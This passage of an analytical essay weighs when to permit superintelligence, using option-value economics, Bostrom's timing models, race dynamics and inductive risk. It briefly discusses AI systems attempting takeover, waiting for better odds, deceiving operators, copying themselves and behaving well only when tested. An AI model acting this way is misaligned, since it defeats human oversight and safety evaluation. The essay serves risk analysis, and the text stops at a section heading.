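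*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes the loss of the Viking 1 Mars lander, which NASA had built to accept software repairs by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander never received another message, so the engineers could not send a repair. An off switch for a superintelligent system could fail in the same way if the fault that made people want to use it also disabled it.

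The example is less gloomy than Yudkowsky makes it, because Viking 1 had by then worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers had got nearly everything right the first time. Yudkowsky attributes this to their extremely good understanding of the physics, and says nobody understands the inside of an AI system nearly as well. Even with a good understanding of the physics, NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months without gravity. No test on Earth had fully reproduced those conditions.

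### How much weaker systems can teach

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there will be a first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that nobody can learn anything about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by building small models of alignment failures and studying deception in systems too weak to do serious damage. Developers can also keep training as capability increases, rather than jumping from a weak system to a strong one. Since AI systems will get better at research gradually, they should be able to help with alignment well before they can overpower anyone.

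In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky replies that the argument never ruled out learning. NASA learned from earlier probes and Mars Observer still failed, so the question is whether people will have learned enough. Several commenters on the essay thought the remaining disagreement was one of degree. One, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks, described a series of critical tries, one at each new level of capability. In his description, each try carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work on the previous level can reduce that chance.

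The total risk from successive generations of systems depends heavily on how much people learn from each one. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of causing an irrecoverable catastrophe. Over ten generations, the total chance is about 65%. If the lessons from each generation halve the risk of the next, the total is about 19%, which would still be horrifying. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people can agree that some mistakes are final and still disagree greatly about the danger. Gradual progress without learning offers no protection, because each generation adds another chance to fail.

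A takeover would also surely be less likely if researchers had more time with near-human systems before those systems were obviously superintelligent. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, guessed that three years would make it about three times less likely. Christiano is not confident that people will get that long. He thinks the change from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world will probably take years rather than decades, and might take months.

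Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. He grants that scientists probably won't reach a strong consensus that AI systems are catastrophically risky until the systems already pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year. Under a consensus condition, this lack of agreement does little harm while a ban is in force, because it keeps the ban in place. It could be disastrous after a government lifts the ban, if restoring the ban requires scientists to agree that the danger is real.

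### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried than either side. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and reject visions of its future that treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference, Narayanan describes AI's transformative effects as happening "over decades", because a new capability changes little until companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and dealt with regulators. If this takes decades, people will have many chances to notice a fault and correct it.

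This is a plausible account of how hospitals and ministries adopt software. The comparison with electricity supports the view that people can correct a technology's faults as it spreads, but it doesn't show that they could withdraw it. People made wiring safer as electricity slowly spread, but they also came to depend on it. Electricity is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main example of a technology that people can no longer give up.

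Slow adoption also does nothing to prevent harm that can happen before a system is widely adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker need not wait for organisations to change. The same would be true of a system that acted on its own. Their answer to misuse is *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, whether or not a customer used AI to design a pathogen. Resilience would help against limited disasters that people can learn from, but it is less clear how well it would work against a system that outperforms the defenders at nearly everything.

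Other writers doubt the time scale or what follows from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can arrive slowly and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects change so fast that institutions will have no time for slow trial and error. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take a position in between. They think AI could spread much faster than electricity did because it runs on existing information technology, and they leave open whether smaller changes would come first and serve as a warning.

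### Observations that would separate the views

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People can collect evidence on the third question now, and that evidence bears on the other two.

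The most useful evidence would be a record of how well safety methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. Before each release, researchers could write down which methods they expect to keep working, and check afterwards. If the methods mostly held, or failed in ways researchers had predicted, Christiano's view would look better. If they kept failing in surprising ways, especially when systems gained new abilities, Yudkowsky and Soares would look right. Failures would be more informative than successes, because Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a long run of successes and still argue that the record can't include the one case that concerns them.

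The pace of progress is easier to observe. Christiano expects earlier systems to do something slightly less impressive before any system can develop a decisive technology. A large, unexpected jump in ability would be evidence against this. Christiano also predicted that AI systems able to double the pace of AI research could greatly accelerate alignment research. If such systems double the pace of AI research and alignment research lags far behind, an important part of Christiano's case will be much weaker.

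An AI system might try to take over and fail, which would give people dramatic evidence that such motives exist while they could still act. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway, because it expects more powerful rivals later. The same post warns that a system with a 95% chance would still be in a new situation, so the lessons from even a thorough study of the failed attempt might not apply to it. The absence of attempts would be hard to interpret, since a harmless system and one waiting for better odds would both make none.

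Evidence about slow diffusion and gradual disempowerment can be found in the organisations that use AI. If ministries and hospitals handed over important decisions within months of each release, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that diffusion is slow. Slow adoption would fit their view, but it would not rule out Kulveit's view that disempowerment is gradual, because people can lose influence slowly too. A better test of Kulveit's view would be to switch the systems off for a week, on a date announced in advance, and see which organisations could still do their work. If fewer could do so each year, people would be losing the ability to withdraw the systems, even if every safety verdict still held.

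## What waiting for more evidence is worth

If people may be unable to remove a superintelligent system, the best time to correct a mistaken safety verdict is before anyone switches the system on. Scientists often revise their verdicts, so a government that waits has a fair chance of acting on a better one. But waiting also causes losses, some of them permanent. Economists can compare these losses with the benefits of waiting, using a method they first developed for decisions about land.

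### Keeping a choice open

A government that is unsure whether to flood a valley can wait a year and still flood it, but it can't undo the flooding. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed how to account for this difference in a cost-benefit analysis, and the economist Claude Henry published the same result that year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a project if its expected value is above zero. But if the project can't be undone and better information is expected, its expected value must exceed the value of waiting and choosing later.

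Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof. Suppose a government can develop a piece of land now or decide next year, when it will know how valuable development is. If it develops now, it has to accept whatever next year brings. If it waits, it can pick the better option once it knows the facts. An analyst who ignores the coming information will undervalue waiting by

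E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E means the average over everything the government might learn. This quantity can't be negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. It is the *option value* of waiting. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value, because another concept already had the shorter name. An OECD chapter on the subject defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It doesn't depend on anyone being averse to risk.

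As Fisher points out, postponing a decision has option value only if new information will arrive and the decision-maker will still be free to act on it. The reason to wait on a safety verdict is therefore that scientists may revise it in response to new evidence. If scientific opinion merely drifted, a government that waited would not get a better verdict.

An irreversible action may still be the right one, as Arrow and Fisher remarked. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote that remark in *Quasi-Option Value*, where they also correct an economist who had confused the option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative.

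### A worked example

Suppose scientists think a system is safe with probability 0.95. A safe system would bring a gain of 100 units of welfare, and an unsafe one a loss of 1,000. A government can deploy the system now or wait for a test. Waiting reduces the gain by 10%. The test detects 80% of unsafe systems and passes every safe one, and the government abandons any system that fails.

- Deploying now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.
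- Waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 75.5.

Deploying now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth 30.5 more. An official who asked only whether the benefits of deploying now outweighed the risks would wrongly approve it.

Now suppose operators could shut down an unsafe system early enough to cap the loss at 100. The probabilities, the test and the loss from delay stay the same.

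| | Loss of 1,000 if unsafe | Loss capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 45 | 90 |
| Wait for the test | 75.5 | 84.5 |

Deploying at once is now the better choice. The test is still informative, but it adds only 4 to the value of waiting, compared with 40 when the loss is 1,000, and the delay subtracts 9.5 in either case. Waiting is better only when the loss that nobody can prevent after deployment exceeds 237.5, so irreversibility alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile here.

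The test doesn't have to be very good. With the larger loss, waiting beats deploying now as long as the test catches more than 19% of unsafe systems. Even a test that catches 80% of them but also fails a third of the safe ones would be slightly better than no test. But waiting without a test is worth only 35.5, less than deploying now.

### When waiting is worth less

That last figure matters for a ban that lasts until there is a consensus. A government gains nothing from waiting alone, and some of the disputes about superintelligence may stay open however long it waits. If they do, delay has drawbacks and no option value. The government might still be right to refuse permission, but only because the system looks too dangerous on present evidence.

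A different problem arises if the evidence comes from the banned activity. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning". Nobody can be sure how much oil lies under the seabed off California without drilling some wells, so uncertainty about the oil is a reason for some drilling. By contrast, biologists can study whether the plants in a forest have medical uses without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions resembled the forest. Superintelligence probably involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can study deception in weaker systems while a ban on superintelligence is in force, but they would need a superintelligent system to learn how such systems behave. Dependent learning is a reason to proceed in small steps, provided that the first step isn't irreversible.

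The theory also gets more complicated when the decision is how much to permit, such as how much computing power a developer may use, rather than whether to permit it. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) gave a mathematical condition for whether the prospect of better information makes people commit less or more at first. In one of his examples, a firm must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price should lead the firm to buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't, because a firm short of machines could not take advantage of a high price.

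Climate policy raises a similar question, since people consume something now that may turn out to do harm later. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence (how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save) is more than twice their risk aversion. The prospect of progress doesn't always justify earlier prevention because people who expect to know more later can also take more risk now, since they will be able to react. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) sets out the conditions under which irreversibility and expected learning make the precautionary principle (roughly, that regulators should act against a serious threat before the science is certain) an efficient rule.

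Some of the economists who developed the original theory think these exceptions matter little. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the later conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the effect survives in Epstein's example once one defines flexibility properly. The dispute hardly matters for a choice between lifting a ban and keeping it, since Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result covers all-or-nothing decisions. The ability to react is more important, because an argument for taking more risk now on the grounds that people can respond later fails if the risk is that they won't be able to respond.

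The hardest objection to waiting is that the loss from delay, which is only 10% of the gain in the worked example, may include people's lives.

### Bostrom's go/no-go calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case that delaying superintelligence would lead to avoidable deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, a large share of the people who died during a year's delay could have been saved.

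The simplest version of the argument offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have on average about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07% a year, that gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

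(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. The general formula allows the quality of life to change too. Launching is better if x is less than 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life.

The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Bostrom considers that figure conservative because it ignores more radical possibilities, such as uploading minds to computers. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%, which is still far more than most people would tolerate in any other technology. The calculation also leaves out option value, since "now or never" rules out waiting. It shows that a very high risk can be better than permanent abstention for people who care only about how long they live, but not that anyone should accept such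 a risk if they could reduce it by waiting.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model therefore lets people choose the date. Safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. If p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay if the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these delays:

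| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

In the row for a 50% risk, the longest wait comes at a moderate rate of progress. Very fast research soon makes the risk small, so a long wait isn't needed, while with very slow research people die during the wait for little gain in safety. Arrow and Fisher's result likewise holds only if waiting teaches people something or improves something.

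The table doesn't show how much risk remains at launch. According to the formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever it was at the start. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people in this model would wait nine years and then accept about a 19% chance that everyone dies. If research halves the risk every year, they would accept about a 3% chance.

Bostrom tries many variations. If people care less about the distant future, they should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life are then worth less to them. If life after a successful launch would also be much better, they should launch sooner. Diminishing returns to extra years make somewhat longer delays worthwhile. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would have a larger effect. If the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, people could wait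 50 years for safety research and lose no more lives than in ten years at today's death rates. Narrower AI tools might produce such a breakthrough, as many supporters of a ban hope, and that would greatly weaken the argument for haste.

Bostrom also distinguishes the time before anyone can build such a system from a deliberate pause after someone has built it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. That early burst might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

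This strengthens Ball's complaint about the *Statement on Superintelligence*, since a ban on development would keep scientists from reaching the stage when they might learn fastest. But Bostrom's plan requires the finished system to stay under control while researchers study it. If the system can copy itself or deceive its operators, the point of no return may come before the pause begins, in which case the pause would have no option value. The plan is much better suited to a system that is dangerous only once people deploy it widely.

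### Launching when the tests allow it

A fixed delay makes poor use of new information, because the launch goes ahead whatever people learn in the meantime. One of Bostrom's models avoids this problem. When the system first exists, its risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and nobody knows which. Safety work then reduces the true risk, and researchers test the system each time that risk has fallen by another 20%. The chance that the system fails a test equals its true risk at that moment. After every test, researchers update their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

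The average of the seven risks is 50%. Leaving aside the safety work, passing one test would lower this estimate to about 20%, and failing one would raise it to about 80%. The tests are good at separating terrible systems from tolerable ones but hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom computes the best policy numerically and finds that it usually involves a short delay. The launch typically comes within a year or two if the system started out fairly safe, and later if it started out dangerous. The tests raise the expected value of the outcome, sometimes because they justify an earlier launch.

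A rule of this kind is close to what a consensus condition should be, because the deployment date depends on the evidence. But the model overstates how reliable the tests are, because it leaves out the possibility that a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well to pass it. Bostrom also notes that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

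They might also keep finding reasons to wait. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but always thinks "not yet". Something similar could happen even if each decision-maker is consistent. If the people in power are always middle-aged and healthy, they can expect to live for decades, so it suits them to wait, and by the time they are old, others like them will have replaced them. Bostrom considers this most worrying under an international prohibition, since no country would be free to go ahead. Rules that permit superintelligence once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory than a ban. But Bostrom doubts regulators could define the standard precisely enough, and the Statement makes no attempt to define one.

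Bostrom lists several other ways in which a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Work may move to secret or military programmes. Computer hardware may keep improving while AI development stops, so that progress is explosive once the pause ends. These possibilities, which the models don't quantify, show that delay in the worked example can make the eventual launch more dangerous as well as causing people to miss benefits.

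### Whose lives count

All of Bostrom's results count only the interests of people alive now, and he explicitly leaves future generations for later work. This choice largely determines how long it is worth waiting. He acknowledges in a footnote that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction and future people count.

The same footnote describes an earlier model by Binder (2021) of when humanity should launch superintelligence if it faces extinction from other causes in the meantime. The answer depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance per year of extinction from those other causes, given that it has not happened yet. Waiting is best as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing at a proportional rate higher than the hazard rate. If h is the hazard rate and research reduces the risk of the launch at a steady proportional rate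 r, humanity should launch when that risk has fallen to h/(h + r).

This is almost Bostrom's formula. The main difference is that Binder's h is the annual chance that humanity dies out, while Bostrom's m₀ is the annual chance that an individual dies, about 2.5%. Suppose h is 0.1% and research reduces the risk of the launch by 10% a year. People who care about humanity's survival should then launch once the risk falls to just under 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. If the risk is 50% today, they should wait about 38 years rather than nine. Much of the disagreement about haste is therefore about whether the death of a generation from old age, when it leaves descendants, is the kind of loss that justifies risking everyone's lives.

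The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has long admired Bostrom's work but was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, and he calls its disclaimer a way of defending reckless conclusions without taking responsibility for them. He also objects that the models measure people's well-being but mostly leave out what people want. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not accept even 1%.

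Häggström's most important point is that a patient can consent to risky surgery or refuse it, but in Bostrom's analogy a few developers or officials would decide for everybody. Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of every person, since that would amount to a permanent ban. The Statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" is a weaker version of the same demand.

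It seems a little unfair to say that Bostrom hides behind a disclaimer, since philosophers often work out the implications of views they don't fully hold, and this paper has "Existing People" in its subtitle. The objection about consent is stronger. Raising average life expectancy doesn't entitle anyone to take the risk on other people's behalf, and Bostrom's own analysis shows that people's interests conflict. The old and the sick have reason to want an early launch, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. But a ban also imposes a risk on people who may not have agreed to it, such as a patient who will die before the ban ends. Consent is a good reason to put the decision to a vote, but it doesn't settle how people should vote.

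### How rivals destroy the value of waiting

So far, a developer who waits has always been able to deploy later, but a rival may take that option away. In the worked example with a loss of 1,000, suppose that a second developer has an equally good system and will deploy it at once if the first holds back. The rival would then take the whole gain, but an unsafe system would harm both. Waiting is now worth −50 to the first developer, which is its expected loss from a catastrophe, while deploying is still worth 45. A larger loss doesn't make waiting the better choice. If the loss is 10,000, deploying is worth −405 and waiting −500. The difference is 95 whatever the size of the loss, because both developers suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it.

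Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory on this fact. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and is known for its "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rivals deploy even though each expects to lose by it. In the model, V is the value of a safe system, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I the cost of deployment. The player who deploys second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are

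first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. A player prefers to go first if V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], which doesn't depend on D. But going first has a positive expected value only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which rises with D. The suicide region lies between these two thresholds. For example, if the winner takes everything, the system is safe with probability 0.95, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe and deployment costs 10, then the players will race for any prize worth more than about 10.5, although going first has a negative expected value unless the prize is worth more than about 63. If each player would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, the second threshold rises to about 116 and the first stays the same.

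A developer who believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an even stronger motive to go first. Tan calls this added motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so those most afraid of a disaster may race hardest. For similar reasons, Tan expects a limited AI disaster would slow the race only if it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

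The result depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the second player gets almost nothing. If rivals can match a leading system within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, coming second might not be so bad. The other is that the rival will certainly deploy. In the worked example, waiting for the test is still the better choice if the rival has less than about a 24% chance of deploying first. That threshold isn't high, but it means waiting can make sense even when developers don't completely trust each other.

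Tan discusses a more hopeful 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In their model, both sides can hold back indefinitely if the harm from a misaligned system is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes players who have not yet started to race, whereas the suicide region concerns players who are already racing. If that distinction is right, an enforced international ban would help preserve the value of waiting by keeping players out of the race. A ban in only one country would preserve much less of it, since developers elsewhere could still go first.

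Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A government could require developers to deposit money, which they would forfeit if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the penalty would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, and Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region. The players could also agree in advance to share the prize. With the numbers above, the second player would need about 45% of it, and it would be remarkable for the United States or China, for example, to concede that much to the other.

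Inspections would also help, at least for a while. A developer who can see that its rival is years behind has no need to hurry. But once inspections show that someone is close, a developer who is about to lose the race has a strong reason to deploy whatever it has. Tan calls this breakout instability and recommends combining inspections with a shared prize. The same danger would arise if a new scientific consensus lifted an international ban for every developer on the same day, since each would know that the others were free to deploy first.

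## How much confidence an irreversible decision requires

A government will still have some doubt when it decides, however long it waits for better evidence. How much doubt it should accept depends on what people stand to gain from a safe system and lose from an unsafe one.

### The basic threshold

Let V be the gain if the system is safe, L the loss if it is unsafe, and p the probability that it is safe. Compared with refusing for good, permission has a positive expected value when

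pV − (1 − p)L > 0

or, rearranged, when

p > L/(L + V)

Only the ratio of the loss to the gain matters.

| Loss divided by gain (L/V) | Confidence in safety required | Largest tolerable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | about 1 in 10,000 |

The last column is a better guide when the stakes are high. Confidence of 99.99% allows a hundredth of the risk that 99% does, although the two percentages look similar.

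In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey applied the same reasoning to skating on a frozen lake. If getting wet is as bad as skating is good, a skater should try the ice whenever it will probably hold. Jeffrey added that a gambler can often choose a stake to match his confidence, but a skater can't arrange to fall in only part way. A government that permits a superintelligent system may likewise be unable to adjust how much it risks to match its confidence.

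The confidence the formula requires depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, and it can be low. In Bostrom's simplest comparison, the gain is 34 times the loss, so a 3% chance of safety is enough. Under the same formula, someone who thinks the loss is 10,000 times the gain needs a 99.99% chance.

### How the option to wait raises the threshold

The basic threshold is the level of confidence above which permitting deployment is better than refusing it permanently. A government that can wait and decide later has a better alternative than permanent refusal, so it should require more confidence before permitting deployment.

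In the earlier worked example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,000, the basic threshold is 90.9%. But deploying now is better than waiting for the test only if

p > dL/(dL + cV)

where d is the share of unsafe systems that the test detects (80% in the example) and c is the share of the gain that waiting forfeits (10%). With these numbers, p must exceed 800/810, or about 98.8%. The formula has the same shape as the basic one, but it weighs only the loss that the test would prevent against the gain that waiting would forfeit. If confidence is between 69% and 98.8%, the government should wait for the test. Below 69%, it should refuse even a system that passes.

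If operators could shut an unsafe system down early enough to cap the loss at 100, the same formula would give a required confidence of 88.9%. Irreversibility therefore raises the required confidence by about ten percentage points, which cuts the tolerable risk from 11% to 1.2%.

All this assumes that the government can decide later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that deciding in stages doesn't always create an option. The decision-maker also needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful choice at the end. A rival may take away the right to act later, so in a race like the one Tan describes, a threshold protects people only if someone can enforce it.

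### Who decides how sure is sure enough

Scientists can estimate p, but L and V depend partly on what people value. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists can leave those value judgments to others.

Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to make value judgments as part of doing science. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain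 reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term they owe to Carl Hempel.

Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that scientists should report a probability and let each user decide. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs more confidence in the result than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the laboratory simply declares the batch safe, its standard will be wrong for one of them, since a standard strict enough for the doctor is too strict for the vet.

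Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. This seems a little hasty, since someone has to put a number in the report. But Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

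Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), gives a more practical reason to doubt Jeffrey's division of labour: scientists make judgements about error long before they report anything. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 and 1990, and got a different count of tumours each time. The paper industry had asked for the 1990 panel, whose seven members settled their disagreements by voting. An article about the panel said that it reached "consensus" when at least four members agreed. Treating doubtful slides as harmless risks exposing the public to a poison, while treating them as cancerous risks needless regulation. Someone who sees only the final figures can't tell which risk the pathologists preferred.

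In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion, on pragmatic grounds, for scientists who advise policymakers.

This dispute matters for a ban that ends when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. Suppose 100 scientists all put the probability that a system is safe at 96%. If they each require 95% to call it safe, all of them will, but if they each require 99%, none will. The evidence and the scientists' beliefs are the same in both cases, but a government that hears only the verdict would lift the ban in the first case and keep it in the second.

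If Rudner and Douglas are right, the word "safe" already includes a judgement about how bad a catastrophe would be. A government should find out what that judgement was before relying on it, and the public may reasonably want a say in it. If Jeffrey is right, the scientists should have reported 96% instead of a one-word verdict and let the government compare that figure with its own threshold. At 96% confidence, a system would pass the basic test if the loss were ten times the gain, but fail if it were 99 times the gain.

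Jeffrey's approach suits a ban better. The legal test could be whether scientists agree that the chance of catastrophe is below a stated figure, which is a separate question from whether they would still agree a year later. Douglas's objection then becomes a reason for evaluators to disclose their judgment calls. If a model behaves oddly in one test out of a thousand, an evaluator has to classify the behavior as either deception or noise, and evaluators should report which way they leaned when they were unsure.

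AI developers already face a version of this problem with *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for some purpose. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that a safety case's main claim, such as that deployment "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", usually comes without a stated level of confidence. The paper examines a small part of one such argument, with seven components, and finds that 95% confidence in that part requires 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same arithmetic, 99.99% confidence in that part would require about 99.9986% in each component.

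This assumes that the argument needs every component and that the components are independent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might support higher confidence in it. They leave open whether any practical method could provide the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Even a precise probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

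P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety report on a superintelligent system states a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 10%. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would barely change if the scientists refined their calculation until the stated risk was one in a billion.

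Physicists faced this problem when people worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. A risk that small would be safe to ignore, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is far larger.

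A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and plenty of serious errors never lead to a retraction. Experts also make such errors when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was fifteen because of a reaction involving lithium-7 that their model left out.

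A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before an earlier collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a safety analysis put the risk of it creating a kind of matter that might consume the planet at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, far more than the stated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark, now the chair of the Future of Life Institute, and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower estimate of the risk.

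The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Physicists had no strong reason to think that a mistake in a safety report meant a collider would destroy the world, but many researchers expect superintelligence to be dangerous unless its safeguards work. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk if the argument is flawed near 100% rather than 10%, which would bring the total in the example to about 1%.

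Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower the estimate of an ordinary risk as easily as raise it. But when the stated risk is one in a million, almost any other estimate would be higher, so doubt raises the estimate. They argue that even if there is a 90% chance that their own method is wrong, a stated risk of one in a billion should still become about one in ten million.

If the loss is 10,000 times the gain, the stated risk of one in a million is well below the basic threshold, but the corrected risk is ten times the threshold. The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about one in 100,000. The later safety report on the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, with three successive arguments about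 black holes. This will be harder for AI systems if the arguments all rely on the same developer's tests and data.

### What a clean test record can show

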